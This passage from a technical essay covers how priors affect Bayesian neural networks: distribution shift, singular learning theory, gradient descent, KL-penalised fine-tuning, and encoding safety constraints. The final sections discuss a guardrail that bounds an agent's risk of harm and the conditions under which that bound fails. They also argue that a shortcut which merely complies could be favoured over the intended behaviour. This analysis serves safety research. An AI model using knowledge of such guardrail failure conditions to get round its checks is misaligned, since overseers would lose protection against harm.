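They then designed a prior, called EmpCov, whose variance depends on the direction in weight space. It gives the first layer's weights a normal distribution with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the weights have variance ε, so they stay close to zero. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of image patches. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

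For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent on noisy digits and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent on digits with impulse noise. For the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it made the Bayesian average competitive with an ensemble of ten trained networks. The standard prior and EmpCov are both ordinary priors with the same λ, yet the choice between them has a large effect on accuracy for noisy images.

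With EmpCov, the Bayesian average still did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast. On MNIST, the convolutional network with EmpCov remained vulnerable to brightness and fog, for a different reason. Brightening every pixel by c adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to the filter's output. Each filter has 25 weights with prior variance 1/100, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 under the prior. The brightness corruption shifts the pixels by 1.44 on average, which moves the filter's output by a random amount with standard deviation 0.72. Izmailov and colleagues built a second prior that keeps these sums small, and it greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog but not on Gaussian noise.

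EmpCov can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the correct digit in the training images but not in the test images. These pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. The fully connected Bayesian network was 87.0 per cent accurate with EmpCov, compared with 90.8 per cent with the standard prior.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, left the weight prior unchanged. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted test images and transforms the activations at each layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those from training. This moves the images back towards directions that the training data constrained. Applied to existing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples on CIFAR-10, ShiftMatch improved performance at the strongest corruption level by 24.6 per cent, compared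 with 12.4 per cent for ensembles. The Bayesian network then outperformed plain deep ensembles, which EmpCov had only matched. Wang and Aitchison acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the other methods were not given a batch of corrupted images.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior depend on the test input. Since inputs from a shifted distribution are usually unavailable during training, the method simulates shifts by drawing subsets of the training data. Drawing subsets can change how common different kinds of image are, but a pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every subset.

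### The gap in singular learning theory

Watanabe derives the free energy formula assuming that all optimal parameters give the same distribution. For a model that predicts labels from inputs, this means that their predictions are the same on inputs the training source produces, but may differ on others. These differences don't affect λ, because λ depends on the loss K(w), which is an average over training inputs. For example, the weight on a pixel that is always black in training adds nothing to λ, regardless of how it would affect predictions if the pixel were lit.

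In regular models, a shift between training and test data can magnify a small uncertainty. The expected error under such a shift is asymptotically proportional to the trace of the inverse Fisher matrix for the training data times the Fisher matrix for the test data, a result that *Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities* builds on. Without a shift, the trace is the number of parameters d. In a linear regression, an input direction with standard deviation 0.01 in training and 1 in testing contributes 10,000 to the trace instead of 1. If the training inputs do not vary at all in that direction, the Fisher matrix has no inverse, so the formula breaks down and the prior determines the error.

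*Asymptotic Bayesian generalization error when training and test distributions are different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2007) derives an upper bound on the error of singular models when the test distribution shifts from the training distribution. It finds that the shift makes otherwise negligible lower-order terms important. An ordinary prior enters the free energy through such a term.

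The choice can also be between whole solutions instead of single weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where the training data do not single out one solution. Suppose that every training photograph shows each animal species in its own habitat. One group of weight settings recognises the animal by its shape and another by the background. Both give the same predictions on all such photographs, so their likelihoods are equal on every such dataset. The √n term that Nagayasu and Watanabe found therefore does not arise, which leaves the λ gap times log n and the constant that includes the prior.

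If the gap is zero, the prior and the volume around each group determine how the weight is split between them. Suppose the split is 9 to 1 in favour of shape. For a photograph of a camel in a living room, the averaged prediction then puts about 90 per cent of its weight on the answer based on shape, whether the network trained on a thousand photographs or a billion. If the gap is not zero, the group with the smaller λ eventually gets nearly all the weight as the training data grow, even if it does worse on unfamiliar photographs, because λ measures only how degenerate the solutions are on the training inputs.

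A sceptical essay, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a learner's generalisation depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and that the theory abstracts away from both. Its example is a learner with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

According to the essay, when this learner has only one data point to fit, it has the lowest λ at a complicated polynomial, because more directions leave that polynomial unchanged. But those directions leave it unchanged at every x, while λ depends only on predictions at the training inputs. If the only data point is x = 1 with output 1, changing θ₁ always changes the prediction at the same rate, so λ is ½ at every solution. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ therefore have the same λ, although they predict 1 and 16 at x = 2.

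Under standard normal priors, the log density at θ₁ = 1, with all other parameters zero, is 2 nats higher than at the nearest setting that computes x⁴. If the prior on θ₁ is narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 47.5 nats lower than at the x⁴ setting. The posterior also depends on the volume around these points, but repeating the training example favours neither. The essay's example does not show λ favouring complexity, but its broader point about the prior holds.

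*From SLT to AIT*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes a way to close the gap. It bounds the total loss of a Bayesian learner on any sequence of n inputs, without assuming that the inputs come from a fixed source. The bound is the total loss of a chosen reference network, plus nε, plus the negative log of the total prior probability of the weights whose predicted log-probabilities match the reference network's to within ε on every possible input.

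The prior on weights that the training data don't constrain now affects the bound. Suppose that matching the reference requires each of 100 weights on pixels that are black in every training image to lie within 0.001 of zero. This adds 483 nats to the bound if the prior standard deviation is 0.1, and 253 nats if it is 0.01. If the network had to match the reference only on the training inputs, these weights would add nothing under either prior.

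The bound assumes that the learner sees the correct label after each prediction and updates on it, so it does not cover a network whose posterior stays fixed after training. It limits the total loss after a shift, but the first few predictions can still be very bad.

### Why training data cannot check such a prior

If a pixel is always black, neither free energy nor cross-validation can reveal a bad prior on its weight. That prior integrates to one and drops out of the marginal likelihood, so widening it from 0.1 to 10 leaves the free energy exactly the same. Predictions on held-out images from the same source do not change either.

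Training inputs can show which directions are silent, but not what to assume about the weights there. Wang and Aitchison point out that Zellner's g-prior, from 1986, also uses the covariance of the inputs but does the opposite of EmpCov. If the inputs have a hundredth as much variance in one direction as in another, EmpCov makes the prior variance of the weights in that direction about a hundred times smaller, and the g-prior makes it a hundred times larger. They suspect that the g-prior suits data whose informative features have very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, where directions with little variation are probably uninformative, a judgment that depends on knowing what images are like.

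The prior can also matter for a long time on rare inputs. Suppose a kind of input turns up once in a million examples, and two solutions with the same λ differ by one nat on each such input and agree everywhere else. Overcoming a prior preference of a billion to one for the worse solution then takes about 20 million examples. The problem would be hard to see in the average test loss, which differs by only a millionth of a nat between the two solutions.

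An ordinary prior can therefore have its greatest influence on rare or new inputs, where the usual tests are least able to detect that influence. A designer can measure how much predictions vary, without needing labels, by drawing networks from the posterior and running them on deliberately altered inputs. But the designer has to think of the alteration first, and a prior that handles one kind may fail on another, as EmpCov did with fog.

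## Does the argument hold for networks trained by gradient descent?

Developers rarely draw a large network from a posterior. Instead, they train a single network by starting from random weights and using gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss. They never write down a prior, but three parts of the procedure can play a similar role: the random starting weights, a penalty on large weights and, for language models, a penalty for moving away from a pretrained model. As developers normally set them, the two penalties differ from an ordinary prior because their influence does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

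### Starting weights

In a linear model, the distribution of the starting weights can act exactly like a prior. When the model has more weights than training examples and the labels contain no noise, gradient descent moves the weights only along directions in which the training inputs vary. In all other directions, the weights keep their starting values. If the starting weights were drawn from independent normal distributions of equal width, the trained weights have the same distribution as the posterior under that prior. In a neural network, the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image also keeps its starting value, because its gradient is zero.

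The match does not hold on the cross. With the loss a²b²/2, gradient descent in very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run starting at a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 ends at a = 0.53 and b = 0. If both starting weights are uniform between −1 and 1, only 3.5 per cent of runs end in the middle square, where both weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring sampling noise, this share is the same for every n. The posterior probability of that square keeps growing with n, whereas gradient descent stops when it reaches an arm.

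Adding Gaussian noise of the right size to every step would remove this difference. As Levine explains, gradient descent with such noise samples weights, in the long run, in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step then includes the slope of log φ, so the prior has to be explicit. Ordinary training gets its noise from small batches of data, and this noise may not have the right size or shape.

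The starting weights can also determine which of several equally good mechanisms a network learns. Levine gives the example of networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. They build their answers from the group's irreducible representations, the basic components of its algebra, and the components they use vary with the random seed.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² to the average training loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying the whole objective by n gives

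n[L_n(w) + (α/2)‖w‖²] = nL_n(w) + (nα/2)‖w‖²

= −log[likelihood × e^(−nα‖w‖²/2)].

The last factor is, up to a constant, a normal prior with variance 1/(nα). With α = 0.0001, the prior's standard deviation is 0.45 at 50,000 examples and 0.045 at five million. A developer who keeps α fixed while collecting more data therefore narrows the prior, and would have to shrink α in proportion to 1/n to keep the prior fixed.

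This changes the leading term of the free energy, because the posterior now concentrates where L(w) + (α/2)‖w‖² is lowest, rather than L(w) alone. On the cross, only the crossing point minimizes this sum. With α = 0.01 and a million examples, the point a = 1, b = 0 computes the same function as the crossing point but has a log posterior density 5,000 nats lower.

Weight decay can also stop the network from learning a real effect. In the regression y = abx with true slope t₀ > 0, the penalty for a slope t is smallest when a and b have equal size, where it equals α|t|. Minimising (t₀ − t)²/2 + α|t| gives t = t₀ − α if t₀ is above α, and zero otherwise. With α fixed at 0.01, a true slope of 0.5 becomes 0.49, and the network never learns a true slope of 0.005, even from unlimited data. A fixed standard normal prior corresponds to α = 1/n, so the threshold goes to zero as the sample size n grows.

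This algebra applies to the minimum of the penalised loss. If training stops early, it may not reach that minimum, and the effect of weight decay then also depends on the number of steps.

### A penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens without any penalty. The best model then puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, even if the reward measures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model π and the pretrained model π₀. The objective becomes

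E[r] − β·KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β·KL(π, π*), where π*(x) = π₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β)/Z.

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, E[r] is its average under π, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Since Z does not depend on π, the best choice is π = π*. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and r/β as the log likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

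The coefficient β therefore sets the prior's weight. Suppose the pretrained model gives a good reply 1 per cent of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the good reply earns one more unit of reward. The optimal probability of the good reply is 2.7 per cent at β = 1, 60 per cent at β = 0.2 and 99.6 per cent at β = 0.1. If the bad reply were a billion times as likely as the good one under the pretrained model, the good reply would need a reward advantage of 20.7β to become equally likely.

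Collecting more human ratings does not reduce the pretrained model's influence. More ratings can make r more accurate, but r does not grow with the number of ratings the way a log likelihood grows with the amount of data. The pretrained model is also easier to interpret than a prior on weights, because it is a distribution over outputs. The choice of pretraining data partly determines this prior.

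The formula describes the optimal model, π*, which Korbak and colleagues note the network may be unable to represent. They also mention that, in experiments, the average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which their account does not yet explain. If rewards under the pretrained model were normally distributed, the optimal models for different values of β would follow this pattern exactly, but that still would not explain why a single training run passes through models similar to these optimal ones.

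In practice, the explicit penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using the penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. At the same divergence, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward. The standard training algorithm also limits how far the model can move in each step, which has a similar effect.

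### Transformers that learn regression

The free energy formula would still be useful for trained networks if gradient descent found solutions in the order in which the posterior favours them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a list of eight numbers and y was t·x plus noise. The task t, a list of eight coefficients, stayed the same within a sequence. The transformer had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

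The researchers drew tasks from a fixed list of M, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a version with unlimited tasks. A network can do well in two natural ways. It can act as a specialist, which memorises the list and works out which task on it best explains the sequence, or as a generalist, which uses ridge regression and works for any task. Both are Bayesian predictors with different priors over tasks, but those priors are part of what the network computes and are separate from any prior on its weights.

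For every finite M, the specialist has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it must store 8M numbers, which is 1,024 for M = 128 and 262,144 for the longest list. As M grows, its advantage in loss shrinks and its complexity should rise. If training resembles internal model selection, networks should learn the specialist directly when M is small, learn the generalist first when M is moderate, and remain at the generalist solution for a very long time when M is large.

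This is broadly what happened. For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. Networks with M up to 128 ended close to the specialist, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Those with M = 182 and M = 256 ended in between. The estimated local learning coefficient of the specialists rose with M, and passed that of the generalist at about the value of M where the fall and rise in loss appeared.

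Two results fit the argument less well. The specialists' estimated coefficient levelled off above M = 32, perhaps because the trained networks only approximated the ideal specialist. And above M = 362 the networks never moved away from the ridge regression solution, although the posterior must eventually favour whichever solution has the lower loss. Carroll and colleagues list insufficient capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as possible causes, but do not determine which is responsible.

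They also assume that the smaller terms of the free energy cancel, including the prior's contribution. That assumption cannot hold for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later switches to a simpler solution with the same loss. The λ log n term always favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss, so in a Bayesian account of the switch, the smaller terms must favour memorisation at first.

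### Agents in a grid

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with the regret G(w), the gap between the best possible average return and the average return of the agent with weights w. The posterior is proportional to e^(−nG_n(w))φ(w), where n is the number of episodes and G_n is an estimate of the regret from those episodes. The estimate corrects for the fact that earlier versions of the agent produced the episodes. The paper proves that the terms of the free energy that grow with n are again nG_n + λ log n. The proof assumes that no possible episode has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the model includes an optimal policy.

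In the experiment, a mouse looked for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid and earned more for reaching it sooner. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse. There were only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the network's regret exactly.

Training went through three stages, each a long plateau in regret, with fairly rapid transitions between them:

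| Behaviour | Mean estimated local learning coefficient | Standard deviation over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell and the coefficient rose. The researchers chose this setting because it most often produced both transitions, whereas in some others the agent skipped the second stage. During the last stage, the coefficient drifted down although the policy barely changed, so gradient descent kept moving towards simpler weights for the same behaviour.

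The theorem predicts the order of the stages but not when they happen. A loss measured in nats has a natural scale, whereas regret has to be multiplied by an arbitrary factor before it can enter a posterior. Making that factor ten times larger divides the critical number of episodes by ten or slightly more. Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between their posterior and gradient descent is unknown, and note that changing the prior could delay or remove a transition of the posterior.

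Stages alone are weak evidence that training resembles Bayesian learning, because gradient descent can produce them without any posterior. Levine describes the case of a deep linear network, whose output is its input multiplied by several matrices in turn. For suitable starting weights, the network learns the separate components of the target independently. With two matrices, a component of strength s grows according to

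da/dt = 2a(s − a),

in suitable units of time. Starting from a = 0.001, a component of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5 and one of strength ½ at time 6.2. Starting from a millionth, these times are 6.9 and 13.1. The stronger component comes first in both cases, and making the starting weights a thousand times smaller only about doubles the wait.

The rise in the coefficient is a more specific prediction, so the evidence for it depends heavily on whether the estimates are accurate. The main experiments in both studies varied the task, so they do not show how much changing the starting weights or weight decay would have moved the transitions.

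### Do the estimates measure the learning coefficient?

Both studies follow the method of Lau and colleagues. They sample weights near a trained network w* from a posterior whose likelihood has a temperature T, usually log n, and calculate

(n/T) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

For the one-weight loss w²/2, the samples have variance T/n, their average loss is T/(2n), and the result is ½, which is correct. In a large network, the sampler would drift away from w*, so the researchers include a normal factor centred on w* with a fixed precision g. Unlike weight decay, this factor matters less as n grows.

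At realistic sample sizes it can still change the answer. A direction in which the loss is hw²/2 contributes

½ · hn/(hn + gT),

so it counts fully only if hn is much larger than gT. With g = 1, T = log n and h equal to one millionth, the contribution is 0.005 at 117,000 examples and 0.25 at 17 million, although the theoretical value is ½. An estimate therefore shows roughly how many directions matter at the chosen settings. That may be a useful measure of complexity, but it is not the limit that appears in Watanabe's theorem.

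Levine raises the more basic problem that the local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum, but the plateaus of a deep linear network are at saddle points, where some nearby weights have a lower loss. The usual definition gives no exponent there, because the volume of nearby weights with loss at most ε above the saddle point's does not shrink to zero as ε does. Elliott and colleagues likewise assume that each stage is at a local minimum.

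### Which functions does the theory favour?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse rejects the objection that gradient descent is not Bayesian. He thinks training is roughly equivalent to sampling at random from the weights that fit the data and are not too far from the origin. The small tanh networks described earlier support this, since Bayes' rule predicted the main trends in what they learned.

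He himself objects that the theory leaves out the prior and the parameter-function map, which he thinks determine how well a network generalises from little data. With infinite data, he argues, any well-behaved learner generalises. A low λ indicates a simple function only if simple functions happen to have degenerate weights. Anyone who assumes that the map favours simple functions no longer needs λ to explain generalisation.

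Several replies defend the assumption for neural networks. One commenter considers a ReLU network with one input, whose output is a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can change without affecting the output until that position reaches the next kink. Simpler functions thus have more free directions. Skalse accepts that this is probably true of neural networks but points out that it depends on how the model turns parameters into functions. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replies that Skalse's own explanation is also a study of singular models, and that researchers are free to relate it to λ.

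Another commenter argues that neither account explains why networks give so many useful simple functions a high probability. A counting argument shows that no simple map can give much probability to very complex functions, but this applies to polynomials as well as to networks.

Skalse's criticism is compatible with the result that an ordinary prior adds only a constant, because that constant can matter a lot when there are few examples.

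### Is a real network large enough, or too large?

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies to real networks, even if they learn in a Bayesian way. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that the formula assumes a fixed number of parameters while n goes to infinity. In the worst case, the sample size needed for the formula to be accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He adds that such worst cases often don't occur in practice.

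He also points out that the formula applies only when the degeneracy is exact. If a direction is only nearly flat, its slight curvature becomes detectable with enough data, and the model then behaves like a regular one, apart from the symmetries built into its architecture.

One of his examples is a network that learns a weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones. If some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its separate components) were exactly zero, the theory would give a definite λ. But in trained networks the i-th singular value falls off roughly like i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5), with no gap between large values and negligible ones. As a simplified calculation, suppose that including a component of strength s improves the fit to n examples by ns²/2 nats and adds a complexity penalty of 1,000 nats. If the i-th strength is i^(−1/2), about 50 components are worth including at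 100,000 examples and 500 at a million. The total penalty then grows in proportion to n, much faster than log n, until every component is included.

His other example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. He cites a calculation, confirmed by experiments, in which the free energy comes mainly from a fixed contribution per neuron, not from the neighbourhood of any singularity. Unlike λ, that contribution need not be a rational number.

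If this picture is right, the prior may matter more than the fixed-size formula suggests. A change in the prior density would affect every neuron's contribution, so the total effect would grow with the width of the network. Vaintrob leaves out much of the mathematics and gives no measurements to support his claim that learning coefficient estimates do not scale as the theory predicts, so parts of his case are hard to check. He still values the experiments, which he thinks measure real statistical properties of learning that do not depend on singularities.

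### An open problem

Levine lists the link between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem called "Opposing staircases" and suggests starting with the deep linear network, where both can be calculated. The first task is to define a suitable coefficient at a saddle point. One candidate uses the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The second task is to prove or refute that this coefficient rises each time the loss falls. As a first check, Levine proposes applying the existing estimator along a simulated training run.

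A related problem is how much the random starting weights matter when more than one behaviour fits the training data. For example, an agent might learn to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a corridor, so "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the data equally well. If the policy is linear, how the positions are encoded as inputs determines which behaviour the agent learns, and the starting weights make no difference. For networks of finite width, the probability of each behaviour is unknown, even with only two hidden units.

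## Can a safety constraint be encoded as a prior?

A hospital might want a dosing network that never exceeds a safe limit, and an AI company might want a language model that never deceives its users. Either could try to build the requirement into the prior or use the training data instead, but the two approaches offer different guarantees.

| Route | What it guarantees | What the designer needs |
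|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty on weights | Nothing about behaviour | A known link between weights and behaviour |
| Prior that scores outputs | Nothing certain, but violations become less likely | A rule that a program can check, and inputs to check it on |
| Architecture or prior that excludes violations | No violations, whatever the data | A formal definition of a violation |
| Bound on predicted harm | An upper limit on the probability of harm, given enough data | A prior that includes the true theory |
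| Choice of training data | Nothing, though it can change which solution is likely | Data that favour the wanted solution |

A soft penalty on the weights, such as a normal prior, is the easiest option to write down but the least useful here. Enough data will outweigh a fixed penalty if breaking the safety constraint improves the fit. Weight decay avoids this problem, but Watanabe's objection about meaning still applies, because nobody knows which weights to penalise to make a model honest.

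### Scoring outputs instead of weights

A designer who can say which outputs are acceptable does not need to know what the weights mean. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a constraint as a set of inputs together with the outputs that the network may or may not give on them. They draw T inputs from this set and multiply an ordinary normal prior φ₀(w) by a score for the network's output on each:

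φ(w) ∝ φ₀(w) · s(f_w(x₁)) · s(f_w(x₂)) ⋯ s(f_w(x_T)).

Here f_w is the function that the weights w compute, and s is high for permitted outputs and low for forbidden ones. The result is still a density over weights, so existing samplers can use it.

Yang and colleagues' main test used hourly records of intensive-care patients. The network had to predict from eight features whether a patient received treatment for low blood pressure. The constraint consisted of two clinical rules, one of which requires treatment for patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate. They removed every patient covered by the rules from the training set, then measured violations on 5,000 inputs sampled from the region the rules cover.

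| | Standard prior | Constrained prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 78.3% | 13.6% |
| Accuracy on test patients | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| F1 score on test patients | 0.222 | 0.290 |

The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, so the constrained network was slightly less accurate overall but better by that measure.

The prior in this experiment was very strong. If the network gives treatment a probability p, its score at each sampled input is proportional to p³⁹(1 − p), the likelihood of 39 invented patients who received treatment and one who did not. At every sampled input, the prior favours a network with p = 0.975 over one with p = 0.5 by 23 nats, or about ten billion to one.

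This is still an ordinary prior, though one with a large constant, because the score is positive for all finite weights. The training set contained no patients in the constrained region, so no label contradicted the rules. If it had, their labels could have outweighed the prior. With 100 sampled inputs and a network that gives all such patients the same p, about 3,800 untreated patients would lower p to ½.

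In a second experiment, the constraint did contradict the labels. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, and the news organisation ProPublica found it biased against African American defendants. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict the tool's high-risk label for 6,172 defendants. The constraint required the predicted risk to match whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

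With the standard prior, the network labelled 35.5 per cent of African American defendants and 10.8 per cent of the others as high risk. With the constrained prior, the shares were 33.5 and 30.6 per cent. The gap narrowed mainly because the network labelled far more of the other defendants as high risk. Agreement with the COMPAS labels fell from 83.7 to 70.8 per cent, as one would expect from a network that no longer reproduces the bias in those labels. All these figures come from the training data.

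To get this result, the researchers first learned a prior that satisfied the constraint, then divided its variance parameters by 30 to 40, which strengthened its pull on every weight. How far a constraint overrides contrary data therefore depends on how much the designer reduces the variance, and a larger dataset with the same bias would need a stronger prior.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their prior cannot guarantee zero violations. Assigning zero probability to every violating network would guarantee this, but they consider such a prior too numerically unstable for gradient-based samplers. They suggest discarding the posterior samples that violate the constraint. In a toy regression problem, 4 per cent of the networks drawn under the constrained prior violated it. All 100 drawn under the standard prior did, so discarding violations would have left no networks.

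If a network passes such a filter on 5,000 random inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that its violation rate on inputs of that kind is below 0.06 per cent. That limit may be too high for a rare but fatal error, and the check gives no information about other kinds of input.

### When labels cover the same inputs

Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, allow any rule that a designer can write as a loss R(w, x), which is zero if the network with weights w obeys the rule at input x. Their prior treats each of k unlabelled inputs as an observation that this loss is zero, with normal noise of standard deviation τ:

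φ(w) ∝ φ₀(w) · exp(−[R(w, x₁)² + … + R(w, x_k)²]/(2τ²)).

A smaller τ makes the rule stricter. A normal approximation to this density serves as the prior for training on labelled data.

The first task used handwritten digits with a background patch that correlates with different labels in training and testing, and the rule was to ignore the background. The second used intensive-care records and the same two clinical rules as the earlier study. In the third, the network predicted the motion of a double pendulum with friction, and the rule was that energy must not increase. The table gives the average rule loss for networks drawn from each prior and for the posterior after training.

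| Rule | Standard prior | Rule-based prior | Standard, after training | Rule-based, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the background | 0.262 | 0.019 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Follow the clinical rules | 0.2867 | 0.0006 | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Never increase energy | 134 | 0.0 | 0.0319 | 0.0025 |

On the digits, training raised the rule loss under both priors because the patch helps predict the training labels. The rule-based prior still cut the final rule loss by more than half, and test accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.2 per cent. On the pendulum, the rule-based prior reduced violations further but did not improve the predictions.

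In the clinical task, the losses under the two priors differed by a factor of nearly 500 before training and hardly at all afterwards. Sam and colleagues note that the clinical rule overlaps with the training objective, so ordinary training teaches much of it. That explains why the loss fell under the standard prior, but not why it rose from 0.0006 to 0.1619 under the other one. Presumably, doctors did not treat every patient who met the criteria, and the labels outweighed the rule.

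Much of the difference from the first clinical experiment is probably due to the inputs on which the rules were enforced. Yang and colleagues enforced them where they had deleted the training data, while Sam and colleagues enforced them on inputs from the same source as the labelled data. The comparison is rough because the datasets and the strengths of the priors also differ.

With either method, a designer can add constraint inputs in proportion to the training data so that the rule doesn't lose influence as the data grows. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (2022) instead imposes the rule on the posterior. Sam and colleagues prefer a prior because they then evaluate the rule only while learning the prior, rather than for every posterior sample. But a prior on weights is specific to one architecture, so to reuse theirs in a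 larger network, they had to train a new prior whose functions gave outputs similar to the original's.

### Making violations impossible

The dosing network has a simpler solution. If its last layer computes

dose = 50 mg/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the output of the layers before it, no setting of the weights, and so no amount of data, can lead to a dose above 50 mg. A prior that excluded all unsafe weights would have the same effect, but the designer would need to find them first.

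This guarantee covers only what the formula states, so the network could still recommend 50 mg every hour. If the limit is wrong and some patients need 60 mg, no amount of data will correct it, as with the coin whose prior stopped at 0.6.

Deception is much harder to exclude this way. Whether a sentence deceives someone depends on what the model represents as true and what the reader comes to believe, and no one can compute either from the text alone. A designer could ban particular words or topics, but that would be a different constraint.

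### Bounding harm with a prior over theories

Bayes' rule can also help with safety when the prior contains no safety constraint. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Their prior is over theories of how the world works.

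They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee votes, the others may outvote that member. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe, but far too cautious if some members hold implausible theories. The guardrail therefore looks for the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | data) · P(harm | action, τ),

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound.

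Bengio and colleagues prove that, once the sample is large enough, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true distribution, that there are finitely or countably many theories, and that no two theories give the same distribution over observations. It also assumes that the prior gives the true theory a probability above zero.

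For example, suppose the true theory gives an action a 50 per cent chance of harm, a rival theory gives it 1 per cent, and the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million. At first the guardrail uses the rival theory and estimates the risk at 1 per cent. It switches to the true theory once the odds against that theory fall below 50 to 1. If each observation favours the true theory by 0.01 nats on average, the switch takes about 990 observations. With a prior probability of one in a billion it takes about 1,680, and with a prior probability of zero it never happens.

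This caution causes false alarms. If one theory has a posterior probability of 5 per cent and predicts certain harm, and another has a posterior probability of 95 per cent and predicts a 1 per cent risk, the guardrail uses the first. It then reports a 100 per cent risk, although the average weighted by posterior probability is about 6 per cent.

If the prior excludes the true theory, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations. Those theories may be wrong about harm, so the guardrail's bound may fail. The guardrail therefore depends on the prior including the true theory, whereas a hard constraint gets its guarantee by excluding possibilities.

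An ordinary prior on continuous weights also violates the assumption, because it gives every setting of the weights probability zero. Bengio and colleagues note that their proof does not extend to uncountable sets of theories, and the classical theorem for continuous parameters does not cover singular models. In practice, computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible settings is finite. But with a billion 16-bit weights, a uniform prior gives each setting a log probability of about −11 billion nats. Many settings compute the same theory, and their probabilities add up, so the true theory could have a much higher prior probability than any single setting.

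The condition that all theories differ in their predictions may not hold. Two theories may agree on everything observed so far and everything the same source will ever produce, yet disagree about a harm that never occurs in those observations. Their odds then stay at the prior odds, as in the silent directions of a network. In the example, the guardrail would report 1 per cent forever unless the prior odds against the true theory were below 50 to 1. The exact prior probability therefore matters unless the data can separate the theories, in which case any nonzero value is enough.

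Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for observations that depend on one another, as an agent's usually do. These bounds still require the prior to give the true hypothesis nonzero probability. The researchers leave to future work how to generate data about harm and how to estimate the posterior well enough.

### Why good data may not be enough

Most current alignment methods change the data or the rewards and leave the prior alone. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this might fail even if the training data specify the intended behaviour so completely that it is the only solution with the lowest loss. That behaviour may require learning many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that complies on most inputs may need fewer effective parameters, which gives it a lower λ. At moderate sample sizes, the posterior would then favour the shortcut.

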